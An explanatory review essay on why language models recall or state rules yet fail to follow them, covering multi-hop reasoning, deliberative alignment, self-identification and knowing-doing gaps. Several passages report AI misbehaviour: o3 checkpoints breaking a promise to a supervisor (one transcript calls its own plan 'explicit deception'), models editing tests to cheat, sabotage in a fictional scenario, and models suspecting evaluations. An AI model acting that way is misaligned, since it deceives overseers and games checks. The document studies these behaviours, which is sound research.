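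Being able to write out steps wasn't enough, however. When the researchers removed the examples with written steps from the training data, Llama recalled the single facts as well as before but became much worse at the two-hop questions, even when they told it to answer step by step. It apparently needed practice writing the right facts in the right order.

Models could sometimes combine new facts without writing out their reasoning. Llama did so when both facts had appeared in the same training document, but accuracy fell back to chance if the document put facts about ten other couples between them. An unfinetuned Llama also did so when both facts were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples.

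Llama also succeeded when one of the two facts came from pretraining. For example, the researchers taught it that Scala is the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, and asked when that language was released. Across 17 datasets of this kind, Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of those from pretraining. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly, about a third of the 64% or so it would have answered if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both.

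Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one familiar fact helps so much. In preliminary tests, differences in rewording, learning rate and the number of passes through the data didn't account for it.

Pangolin under an alias is the harder case because both the alias and the rule are new, which fits the mostly near-zero scores on that test. A failure to join facts can't explain why the model replies in English when the prompt contains Pangolin's name. But following a real rule often requires more than one fact. To follow the rule that X100 models mark their answers during evaluations, a model has to connect the rule with the facts that it is an X100 model and that the prompt is an evaluation.

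### What recent models do without writing

Recent models can do much more without written steps when the facts come from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked two-hop questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Pushkin died. Greenblatt counted a response as an error unless it began with the answer.

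Greenblatt built the questions from facts that rarely appear together, and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. He also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The filler contains no information, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it has to answer.

| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
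| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because nobody outside Google can switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and he puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Newer versions also don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did worse than Opus 4.

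Every model he tested performed at or near chance on four-hop questions, but GPT-6 Astra can now directly answer some questions with four or five hops.

Written reasoning still helped a great deal. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it got 96.8% of all the questions right. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds the same pattern over a longer period. It measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning. This length had been taking about twice as long to double as a comparable measure for models that reason in writing, and Redwood Research attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

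In another test, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 complete tables of the facts for each hop, still without letting it reason. With the question and tables repeated several times, it answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. This test is much easier than one that relies on stored facts, because the model only has to match text. The result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in retrieving the facts from the weights, which writing them down would help with.

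These results are weak evidence about a newly taught rule. The facts about Tesla and radon appear in a huge number of documents, whereas a company's new rule may appear in a few thousand that all come from one source. Balesni and colleagues' models recited their new facts almost perfectly but couldn't combine two that they had learned from separate documents. Greenblatt notes that newly taught facts seem to behave differently, and his test doesn't include any.

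The form of the questions matters even more. A question about the element whose number equals Tesla's age at death specifies every lookup the model has to make, but the weather question doesn't mention the language Pangolin speaks. A model could therefore be excellent at making a series of lookups when a question specifies them and still never start the ones that lead to the rule.

### Training a model to recite its policy

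Developers can raise W directly by training a model to recall its rules while it reasons. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for this and used it on the company's o-series, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. Previous methods had used a written safety policy only to decide which replies to reward, so the text of the policy never reached the model being trained. Guan and colleagues, who developed the new method at OpenAI, wanted the model to know the text and consult it. The procedure has four steps:

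1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any data about safety.
2. They collect prompts that raise safety questions and put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt. The model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters the results, and the developers then delete the system prompt from the record.
3. They finetune the model on what is left, which is the user's prompt, the reasoning that refers to the policy, and the answer.
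4. They use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that has access to the policy, to improve how the model uses its reasoning.

Deleting the system prompt before finetuning is crucial. The policy was in the model's context when it first wrote the reasoning. In finetuning, the model has to predict the same reasoning without the policy in its context, so it has to learn both the content of the policy and to bring it up when reasoning.

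In OpenAI's published example, a user asks for an untraceable way to pay for a porn site. The request is in a simple letter-substitution code, with instructions not to print the decoded text. The o1 model decodes it in its chain of thought, writes "Let's check the policy", works out that the user is asking for help in evading the police, and refuses. The policy is not in the prompt, and the coded text shares hardly any words with it. The model writes its own cues for recalling the rule, first by decoding the request and then by deciding to consult the policy.

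OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and at answering harmless requests that merely look dangerous. It also reported that the training carried over well to unfamiliar situations. However, o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the recited policy contributed.

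The model also learns from more than a description of the policy. Each training example contains some of the policy, a demonstration of recalling it and a demonstration of obeying it, and the reinforcement learning then rewards obedience. A model might learn to refuse from the demonstrations, without using the policy it recites. In an online discussion, a commenter called williawa, who has tried the method, argues that it would work even if nobody looked at the reasoning. On this view, the finetuning has roughly the same effect as keeping the policy in the prompt, and the reinforcement learning then teaches the model to follow it.

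OpenAI kept the finetuning step when it changed the behavior it wanted from the models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the same routine of adding the policy, recording the reasoning and removing the policy. The earlier policy asked the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, while the new training has it choose one of three kinds of response. Other groups have used the method to transfer safety reasoning from large models to small ones, and it is now a baseline for methods that begin with training on documents.

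### What written recall leaves unsolved

Written reasoning doesn't remove the retrieval problem, because something in the conversation still has to lead the model to write about the rule. This may be easier than retrieving the rule itself, since one general habit, such as checking the policy, can cover hundreds of rules. But the habit has to extend to situations that the training didn't cover. According to williawa, models trained without filtering brought up the relevant part of the policy about 80–90% of the time it applied. For a model trained only on single exchanges and then used in longer conversations, the rate might be 50%, or about 90% if the developers had filtered out training examples that omitted the policy. These are rough figures from an informal comment, but a drop of that size would mean that many failures occur because the model never wrote about the rule.

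A model's reasoning can also mention a rule without concluding that it applies. For example, the X100 model's reasoning often included arguments for and against adding its mark.

A model that writes about a rule may still get it wrong. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the two open models' chains of thought can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect OpenAI's standard safety policies. OpenAI chose not to put training pressure on the content of the reasoning because this can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

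Training may also encourage such errors. Reasoning models learn to explore wrong paths and backtrack, which helps with puzzles. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) argues that the same habit leads to false statements on factual questions. In its example, a model correctly names Mount Everest but writes while reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 meters tall. The paper's hypothesis is that models memorize the false statements they generate this way during training. Reciting a rule of conduct wrongly could be worse than not reciting it at all. If the model wrongly writes that Pangolin answers in French, and it uses its context well, it will reply in French.

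Even appropriate reasoning doesn't guarantee the right action. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used deliberative alignment to train six smaller models, with seven reasoning models as teachers. The students learned to reason about safety as their teachers did but still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer.

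The unsafe answers also resembled what the student would have written before the training. The word probabilities of the trained and original models differed less on unsafe answers than on safe ones, and their activations were more alike. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore picked, from the eight responses, the one whose activations were least like the original model's. On average, this cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests. The results suggest that the training added new reasoning without removing old tendencies, which could still determine the answer. Sometimes a model reasons its way to the correct action and then takes a different one. Those cases belong with failures to follow rules that are already in the model's context.

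A model may act in line with a rule before writing anything about it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. One of them was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained through deliberative alignment, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). Ri and colleagues trained a probe on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The first word itself was almost no help in predicting this. But given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the probe rated the refused request as more likely to be refused between 84% and 95% of the time, depending on the model.

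Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early prediction could simply mean that most requests were easy to classify, so they tested whether the rest of the reasoning made a difference. When they kept the first 20% of a chain of thought and had the model continue from there several times, the outcome rarely varied. Some chains appeared to change direction, with a sentence that favored refusing followed by one that favored helping. In about 74% of these changes, the outcome was already almost fixed.

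They also compared the models with reasoning switched on and off. The usual response stayed the same for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models helped with more requests of both types, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on Russ and Hay, where writing out the steps made a large difference. The explanation is probably practice. The models had learned from many examples to refuse harmful requests, so they could refuse without first writing out a policy. A model that has only read about Pangolin has no such practice, and it may have to write out the rule before it can reply in German.

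A model's chain of thought doesn't reliably show which rules it is following. The reasoning may include a rule that had no influence on the reply, or leave out one that did. Such omissions become more likely as models get better at combining stored facts without writing them down.

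## Whether the model takes the rule to be about itself

A model can recall the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" and still reply in English because nothing connects Pangolin with the model. The fictitious-chatbot experiments avoided this problem because the model was asked how Pangolin would respond, so it only had to imitate a character. An assistant that has read documents about its own rules usually isn't asked to do that.

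Berglund and colleagues illustrate the missing connection with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and can't remember who he is. He reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt but doesn't know that the story is about him. If it mentions that Pitt needs a daily medication for a serious illness, he won't look for the medication until he thinks, "Maybe this Brad Pitt is me!" He lacks what is called self-locating knowledge.

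Pitt could remember his name, know that the story is about him, and still leave the pills in the cupboard because he dislikes the side effects. To follow a description of conduct, a reader therefore has to retrieve it, take it as a description of himself (self-application, in a model's case), and be disposed to conform to it.

Berglund and colleagues' formal definition of situational awareness, which they offer only as a sketch, tests motivation as well as self-knowledge. It requires that whenever a model knows which output would earn it the highest reward, it produces that output. A model that knew exactly what it was but wasn't motivated by reward would fail this test, as would a model that didn't know it was a model.

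### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and found signs that the models did not fully apply the documents to themselves. They asked open-ended questions about values in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A model that fully identified with Claude should give the same answer to both, but the answers differed. The difference remained when the researchers added conversations in which the assistant gave good answers in line with the constitution, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the model is not fully attaching to the Claude persona.

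Retrieval could also explain the difference. The documents mention Claude constantly, so the name may be a better cue than "you" for recalling them. The same ambiguity arises when a system prompt names the model's family. A prompt that described Claude as somebody else's assistant and then asked "what do you think" would supply the cue without telling the model that it is Claude.

The name also affected behavior in a fictional scenario where an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a random name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that another name detaches it from the character that safety training shaped. But that training consisted mostly of chat conversations, so the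 name may trigger behavior the model practiced in training rather than recall a description it has read.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Disposition is easier to study because researchers can keep the description the same and change the model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using descriptions of a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which is how much a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behavior.

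The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used synthetic document finetuning to teach models Python coding preferences attributed to OpenAI's grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. According to some documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, which build a list in one line, over for-loops, which build it step by step. Other documents cover quotation marks and error handling. The documents describe the preferences but contain no demonstrations of them.

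In early runs, the models reliably answered direct questions about these preferences but often failed to use them when writing code. To make the preferences more prominent, Højmark and colleagues left out the web text and the opening marker that Slocum and colleagues had used to stop a taught fact from turning up everywhere.

Højmark and colleagues also found that they couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please by teaching it about a single preference, because its behavior changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model that they trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law requires list comprehensions. It reasoned that leadership cares about EU law and began to use comprehensions. They call this belief transfer.

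Their solution is to put two parties in conflict and train two copies of the model. One copy reads that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other reads the reverse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues give the simplest form of the resulting measure:

grader gap = *R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants not-*f*) − *R*(*G* wants not-*f*, *D* wants *f*)

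*R* is the share of programs that contain feature *f*, here comprehensions. *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing party. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. If the model followed the users' preference instead, the figures might be 30% and 80%, and the gap would be −50 points. The gap would be zero for a model that used comprehensions 60% of the time regardless of what it had read, and also for a model that never retrieved either preference while coding.

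Because both copies read about both styles, the subtraction removes any general tendency to use comprehensions. For most results, the researchers use log odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. In the example, the gap becomes ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.23.

### Models with known preferences

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favored the party it was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

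The results were worse for the version trained to please users. On the three other coding tests, its average gap still leaned slightly toward the grader. Training had moved the gap toward users on all four tests, but the original model already leaned toward the grader. The method therefore detected the change, but on those three tests it would have misidentified whom the model was trained to please.

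The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader, and OpenAI didn't make Kimi, so some of the difference between the two models may be because Kimi had less reason to treat the documents as being about its own grader.

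### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve its o3 model's capabilities. None had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read.

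The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on a test that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The honesty experiment tested a behavior with higher stakes than code style. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another set claimed the reverse. In the test, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish its task, but it could get permission only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

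| Belief taught by the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs changed the rate of promise-breaking by 16 points in the early checkpoint and 78 in the late one. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the large effect came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they all discuss honesty at length. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

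In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even when the agent completes the task. It reasons that honesty would be correct if the test measured honesty. But the grader runs unit tests, which it expects an honest answer to fail, so it concludes that this must be some other kind of evaluation. It makes the promise, calls its own plan "explicit deception" and uses the tool. The model had clearly retrieved leadership's preference before acting against it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

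### Disposition and retrieval

Missing knowledge can't easily explain why the checkpoints behaved differently. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly about the coding preferences, all four checkpoints almost always named the grader's preference correctly. They also recalled the other party's preference well, with no consistent trend across checkpoints. The same documents produced similar recall but different behavior, which suggests that some of the gap between reciting a rule and following it depends on what the model is disposed to do.

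Answering a direct question is easier than retrieving a preference in the middle of a task, though, and the late checkpoint mentioned the taught preferences in its reasoning more often than the early one. Among the longest chains of thought on ten of the coding tests, the rate was about 11% for the late checkpoint and 1% for the early one. Better retrieval therefore accounts for part of the rise.

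To control for this, the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference. The average grader gap still very probably rose. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests, and none on several, so the remaining sample is small and unusual.

A model's disposition may also affect what it retrieves. One that tends to please its grader, for example, may be more likely to retrieve the grader's preferences. The o3 checkpoints mentioned those preferences far more often than anyone else's, which rarely came up.

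The recall tests provide some evidence for this. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly stated what EU law prefers only 27% of the time when its training documents also described an opposing preference of leadership. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it was right every time. They reran the original test and sorted 312 answers by type of error. In 18% of them, the model recalled both preferences and then gave leadership's, reasoning about what leadership would want. Even a simple recall question can therefore partly measure whom a model is trying to please, so a low *R* doesn't always mean the model failed to learn the rule.

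The rise could also come partly from the model more often taking the description to apply to itself. Højmark and colleagues found that the late checkpoint reasons more than the early one about whether someone is testing or scoring it. If it more often assumes that a grader is present, it will follow the grader's preferences more often even if it is no more inclined to please graders. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that OpenAI's grader will score the answer, without mentioning what the grader prefers. If the early checkpoint's gap then rose to match the late one's, the checkpoints would differ in whether the model treats the description as applying to its present situation.

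### When models doubt planted facts

The method works only if the models accept what the documents claim. A model that recognized the claims as planted might guess the purpose of the experiment and behave accordingly. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion, using other models to flag candidates and then reading the flagged answers themselves. They found one suspicious answer, in which a model trained to cheat wondered whether the information about grading was a "red herring". None came from the o3 checkpoints. This is only partly reassuring, because the search could not detect doubts that a model didn't write down.

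The comparison between checkpoints could also be distorted if later checkpoints doubt the documents more. After more reinforcement learning, a model might find it plausible that graders check code style but absurd that OpenAI's leadership cares about quotation marks. When the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower ratings to the documents about every party, with no clear bias toward the grader. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not reflect how training on that document affects it.

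A small gap is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results. They acknowledge that a gap of zero on an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. The o3 results come from a single reinforcement learning run.

The method's most awkward result comes from a simpler version that states the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints again favored the grader, but the late one didn't consistently favor it more than the early one did. When the preferences were in the system prompt, for example, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Højmark and colleagues think models recognize the stated conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrote "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" With the preferences in the user's message,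 GPT-5.5's gaps were 19 and 40 points in the grader's favor. Adding a short label that hinted at a hidden task changed them to 9 and 5 points against the grader.

Suspicion is a plausible explanation, and the late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps in the prompt version. But the researchers distrust the prompt results partly because they expected reward-seeking to rise during training, and the document method gave the ranking they expected. The prompt version also passed a check in which the researchers told a model whom to please and the method correctly identified the favored party. This leaves some doubt about how much the late checkpoint's disposition had changed.

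## Rules that are known or in plain view and still not followed

When the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise, it had something to gain by ignoring what it knew leadership wanted. Other models state a rule correctly and then don't follow it, even though they have no apparent reason to resist it.

An evaluator can distinguish this failure from failed retrieval by putting the rule in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning and seeing whether the behavior changes. If Pangolin still replies in English when the sentence about German is in its context, retrieval can't be the cause. The evaluator can then ask which language the reply should be in, to test whether the model takes the rule to apply, and ask outright for a reply in German, to test whether it can write one. A model that passes both checks can identify the rule and follow it, so if it still answers the weather question in English,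 something else must be determining its reply. These failures lower C, the rate of in-context use, and better recall won't fix them.

### The right values and the wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, came close to running this test. They had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, play a gambling game with colored buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own fixed average, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The prompt told Gemma to follow a standard method, the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm: write the algorithm down, compute a value for every button, and choose accordingly. In the version Gemma wrote,

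value = average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The algorithm picks the button with the highest value. For an untried button, *n* is zero and the value is infinite, so the player has to try every button once before repeating any.

In 87% of cases, the values Gemma computed ranked the right button highest. Even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what the researchers call a greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Under their definitions, the greedy choice differs from the right one only while some button is still untried. Gemma's typical mistake was therefore to keep passing over buttons it had never pressed.

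In the response that Schmied and colleagues print, Gemma gives blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and all the untried buttons infinity. Its arithmetic is off, but infinity would still exceed the correct values for blue and green. It then writes that green has the highest value and presses green, adding that it will explore the others later. Schmied and colleagues counted reasoning as correct if the computed values favored the right button, whatever Gemma concluded from them. In this example, Gemma drew the wrong conclusion from its list of values and then acted on that conclusion. Some of the 58% may be failures to finish the reasoning rather than failures to act on it.

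Gemma could use information about the buttons once it had some. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the algorithm.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning, using the game's payouts as the reward. Both then played better. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, after first falling during training. An extra point for each untried button helped more, raising the share from about 50% to 70%. Finetuning on the algorithm's choices brought the model roughly level with the algorithm, even when the examples contained no reasoning. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap only in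 the 27-billion-weight model, before any such training, so their evidence is that the smaller models played better after training.

### Strategies a model can describe but not carry out

Gemma's last step was easy because it only had to name a button. Carrying out the strategy is harder in Singh's *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026). Its eight questions concern a textbook market in which two cafés choose locations and prices, and customers weigh the price against the walk. Three of them require the model to work backward from market data, for example to infer a rival's costs from its prices. An AI judge scored separately whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied the principle correctly.

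Singh compared GPT-4.1-mini, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, with GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering. One prompt split the task into phases for stating the principles, generating predictions, and then deciding.

| Model and prompt | Described | Carried out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain | 29.6% | 0.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, in phases | 33.3% | 3.7% | 29.6% |
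| GPT-5-mini, plain | 37.0% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, in phases | 25.9% | 25.9% | 14.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini carried out a strategy correctly in one of 135 answers across Singh's five prompts. Singh attributes this to the model's limited ability to make the several inferences that lead from the principle to the answer. Singh concludes that working in phases closes the gap completely for GPT-5-mini.

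The table supports a weaker claim. GPT-5-mini's two rates became equal partly because it described the right strategy less often. The remaining gap of 14.8% makes sense if that column counts answers that described the strategy without carrying it out. Each row covers 27 answers, so with phases, seven described the strategy and seven carried it out. If the column does count those answers, only three did both, compared with two under the plain prompt. GPT-5-mini did get better at the task, but one more answer that did both is hardly evidence that it learned to act on what it said.

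Another prompt required the models to state and commit to a framework before solving the problem. This slightly improved GPT-4.1-mini's overall performance on the eight questions but worsened GPT-5-mini's. Reciting principles first is therefore not a reliable remedy, at least when the hard part is applying them.

### Needing a tool and not calling it

A model may also have information about what it should do without stating it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it.

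By this standard, the models either failed to call a tool they needed or called one they didn't need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator but didn't call it on 39% of the arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B did this on only 3.5%, but called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2%.

To find out what information the models had, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it needed the tool. In most of the errors, the probe was right but the model did the opposite. When the researchers used the probe to force or block tool calls on new problems, Qwen3-8B's error rate in arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

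So the activations contain useful information that the model doesn't use well, but it is less clear whether this amounts to knowing. Long calculations look different from short ones, and a model can represent a calculation's length without having judged that the calculation is too hard for it. The probe may have learned to predict failure from how the problem looks. This possibility fits its weaker performance on factual questions, where difficulty is harder to see.

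### Habits that override knowledge

Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replies: "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such replies to the way developers assemble the data that turns a base model into an assistant. Each dataset teaches one behavior, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes, but it also contains accidental patterns in wording or format. The model can learn to produce the behavior whenever one of those patterns appears.

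Haiku's answers depended on small differences in wording. The researchers asked it whether 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It wrongly answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Its correct answers show that it could do the sum and judge the claim. Failed retrieval is also a poor explanation, because the sum was in the prompt. However, Haiku wrote "No" before the correct sum. Having it work out the sum first would show whether it still answers "no" after writing the correct result.

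Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released theirs. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replies that he didn't. Its training data include about 250 examples in which the answer correctly rejects a question like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". The researchers trained versions of the model with fewer of these examples, or with added examples in which the answer accepts a true invention. Either change made the model less likely to reject true facts, and it still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. This is good causal evidence that the examples taught Tülu 3 to respond to the form of the question.

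A habit could override a rule of conduct in the same way. If an assistant has practiced answering English questions in English many thousands of times, a sentence about German may have too little influence on the first word of its reply, even when the model can say what the sentence requires. Additional context can weaken a habit. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges showed rejections. Anthropic's published system prompts also made the failures in Claude models much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

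### Stated values and recommended actions

Values are looser than rules, and it is harder to say when a model has failed to follow one. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. They then had the models choose among four courses of action in situations taken from 3,000 Reddit posts, with each option representing a different value. They compared how strongly a model endorsed each value with how often it chose the matching action. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who took a shorter version. (The researchers recruited 55 people and excluded eight who failed attention checks.)

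*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested six models on a different set of 14,784 actions and also found a poor match between the models' stated values and the actions they chose.

These low correlations don't show that the models broke a rule they held. Someone who values tradition highly may reasonably ignore it when a friend asks about a pension. Some options are also better advice than others, whatever value they represent. In one example, a separated mother is upset that her son will meet his father's new partner, and one option is to propose a meeting with the father. Many people would recommend that without caring much about the value behind it. The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 also means little, because each correlation compares only ten pairs of numbers, and the human participants gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4% of the time.

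Huang and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a rule in plain view, because the prompt named the value. They asked four of the models either to pick the action that best expressed the value or to answer as a person who strongly holds it. The gap between recognizing an action and choosing it was small. Models picked the right action 88.7% of the time on average, and did somewhat worse when playing the person. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. It grew to as much as 10% when the researchers counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly, but accuracy on those questions could only fall or stay the same.

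### Separate pathways or missing skill

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) offers a single explanation for cases where a model explains a procedure correctly and then carries it out incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it gave a correct method and correctly compared the same two numbers as an example.

Zhang argues in three steps that models develop separate pathways for instruction and execution, and calls the result "computational split-brain syndrome". First, a model's representation of "9.11" mixes all the contexts in which it appears, including dates and software versions, so the model doesn't reliably treat it as a number. Second, the network can't multiply exactly in a single pass, and instead learns patterns that link problems to answers. Third, the model is trained to predict both explanations of multiplication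 and worked examples as text, and nothing in this objective makes it follow the explanations when it calculates.

Only the last step is relevant to most rules of conduct, because following a rule such as "reply in German" requires no exact arithmetic. Zhang's main evidence for this step is that LLaMA2-7B-chat represents instructions, equations and word problems about the same 250 calculations in separate clusters. But these texts differ in vocabulary and form, so their representations would probably cluster separately even if the model used the instructions whenever it calculated.

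A simpler explanation is that describing a procedure is often easier than performing it. A student can explain long division and still make mistakes doing it. If so, the gap should shrink when the action is easier or the model is more capable. GPT-4.1-mini's failures in the café market fit this explanation well. But a lack of skill doesn't explain Haiku's answers about 2+5 or Sonnet 4's error with decimals, because each model got the same problem right in another wording or setting.

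Separate pathways don't explain these cases well either. Sonnet 4 compared the decimals correctly while explaining the method, so instruction and execution worked together when they were in the same text. Zhang also predicts that models will succeed with familiar formats and fail with new ones, but Haiku failed on the plain "Is 2+5=7?" and succeeded when the sum was in square brackets. A habit tied to particular wordings explains this better.

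Other results are evidence against a complete separation between what models write and what they do. With ten buttons, the larger Gemma models tried about 65% of them when they reasoned in writing and only 25% when they didn't, so the written reasoning affected their behavior. Slocum and colleagues' models also used false facts in practical tasks after being trained only on text about them. These results are still consistent with a weaker version of Zhang's claim, that training on a description doesn't guarantee that the description will govern behavior.

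### How far the results apply to newer models

All the models in these studies now have successors, from the oldest, Gemma 2 and LLaMA2, to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and the Qwen3 models. Newer models should do better where the trouble was missing skill, as GPT-5-mini already did compared with GPT-4.1-mini. But the gap between stating a rule and following it has probably not disappeared, since the much more recent GPT-6 Astra often failed ICLWorld tasks whose rule it could state.

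Habits from training data may not fade as models get larger. Murray and colleagues tested three accidental patterns in the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all trained on the same example conversations. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. In the 8-billion-weight version, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which.

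## What happens inside the network

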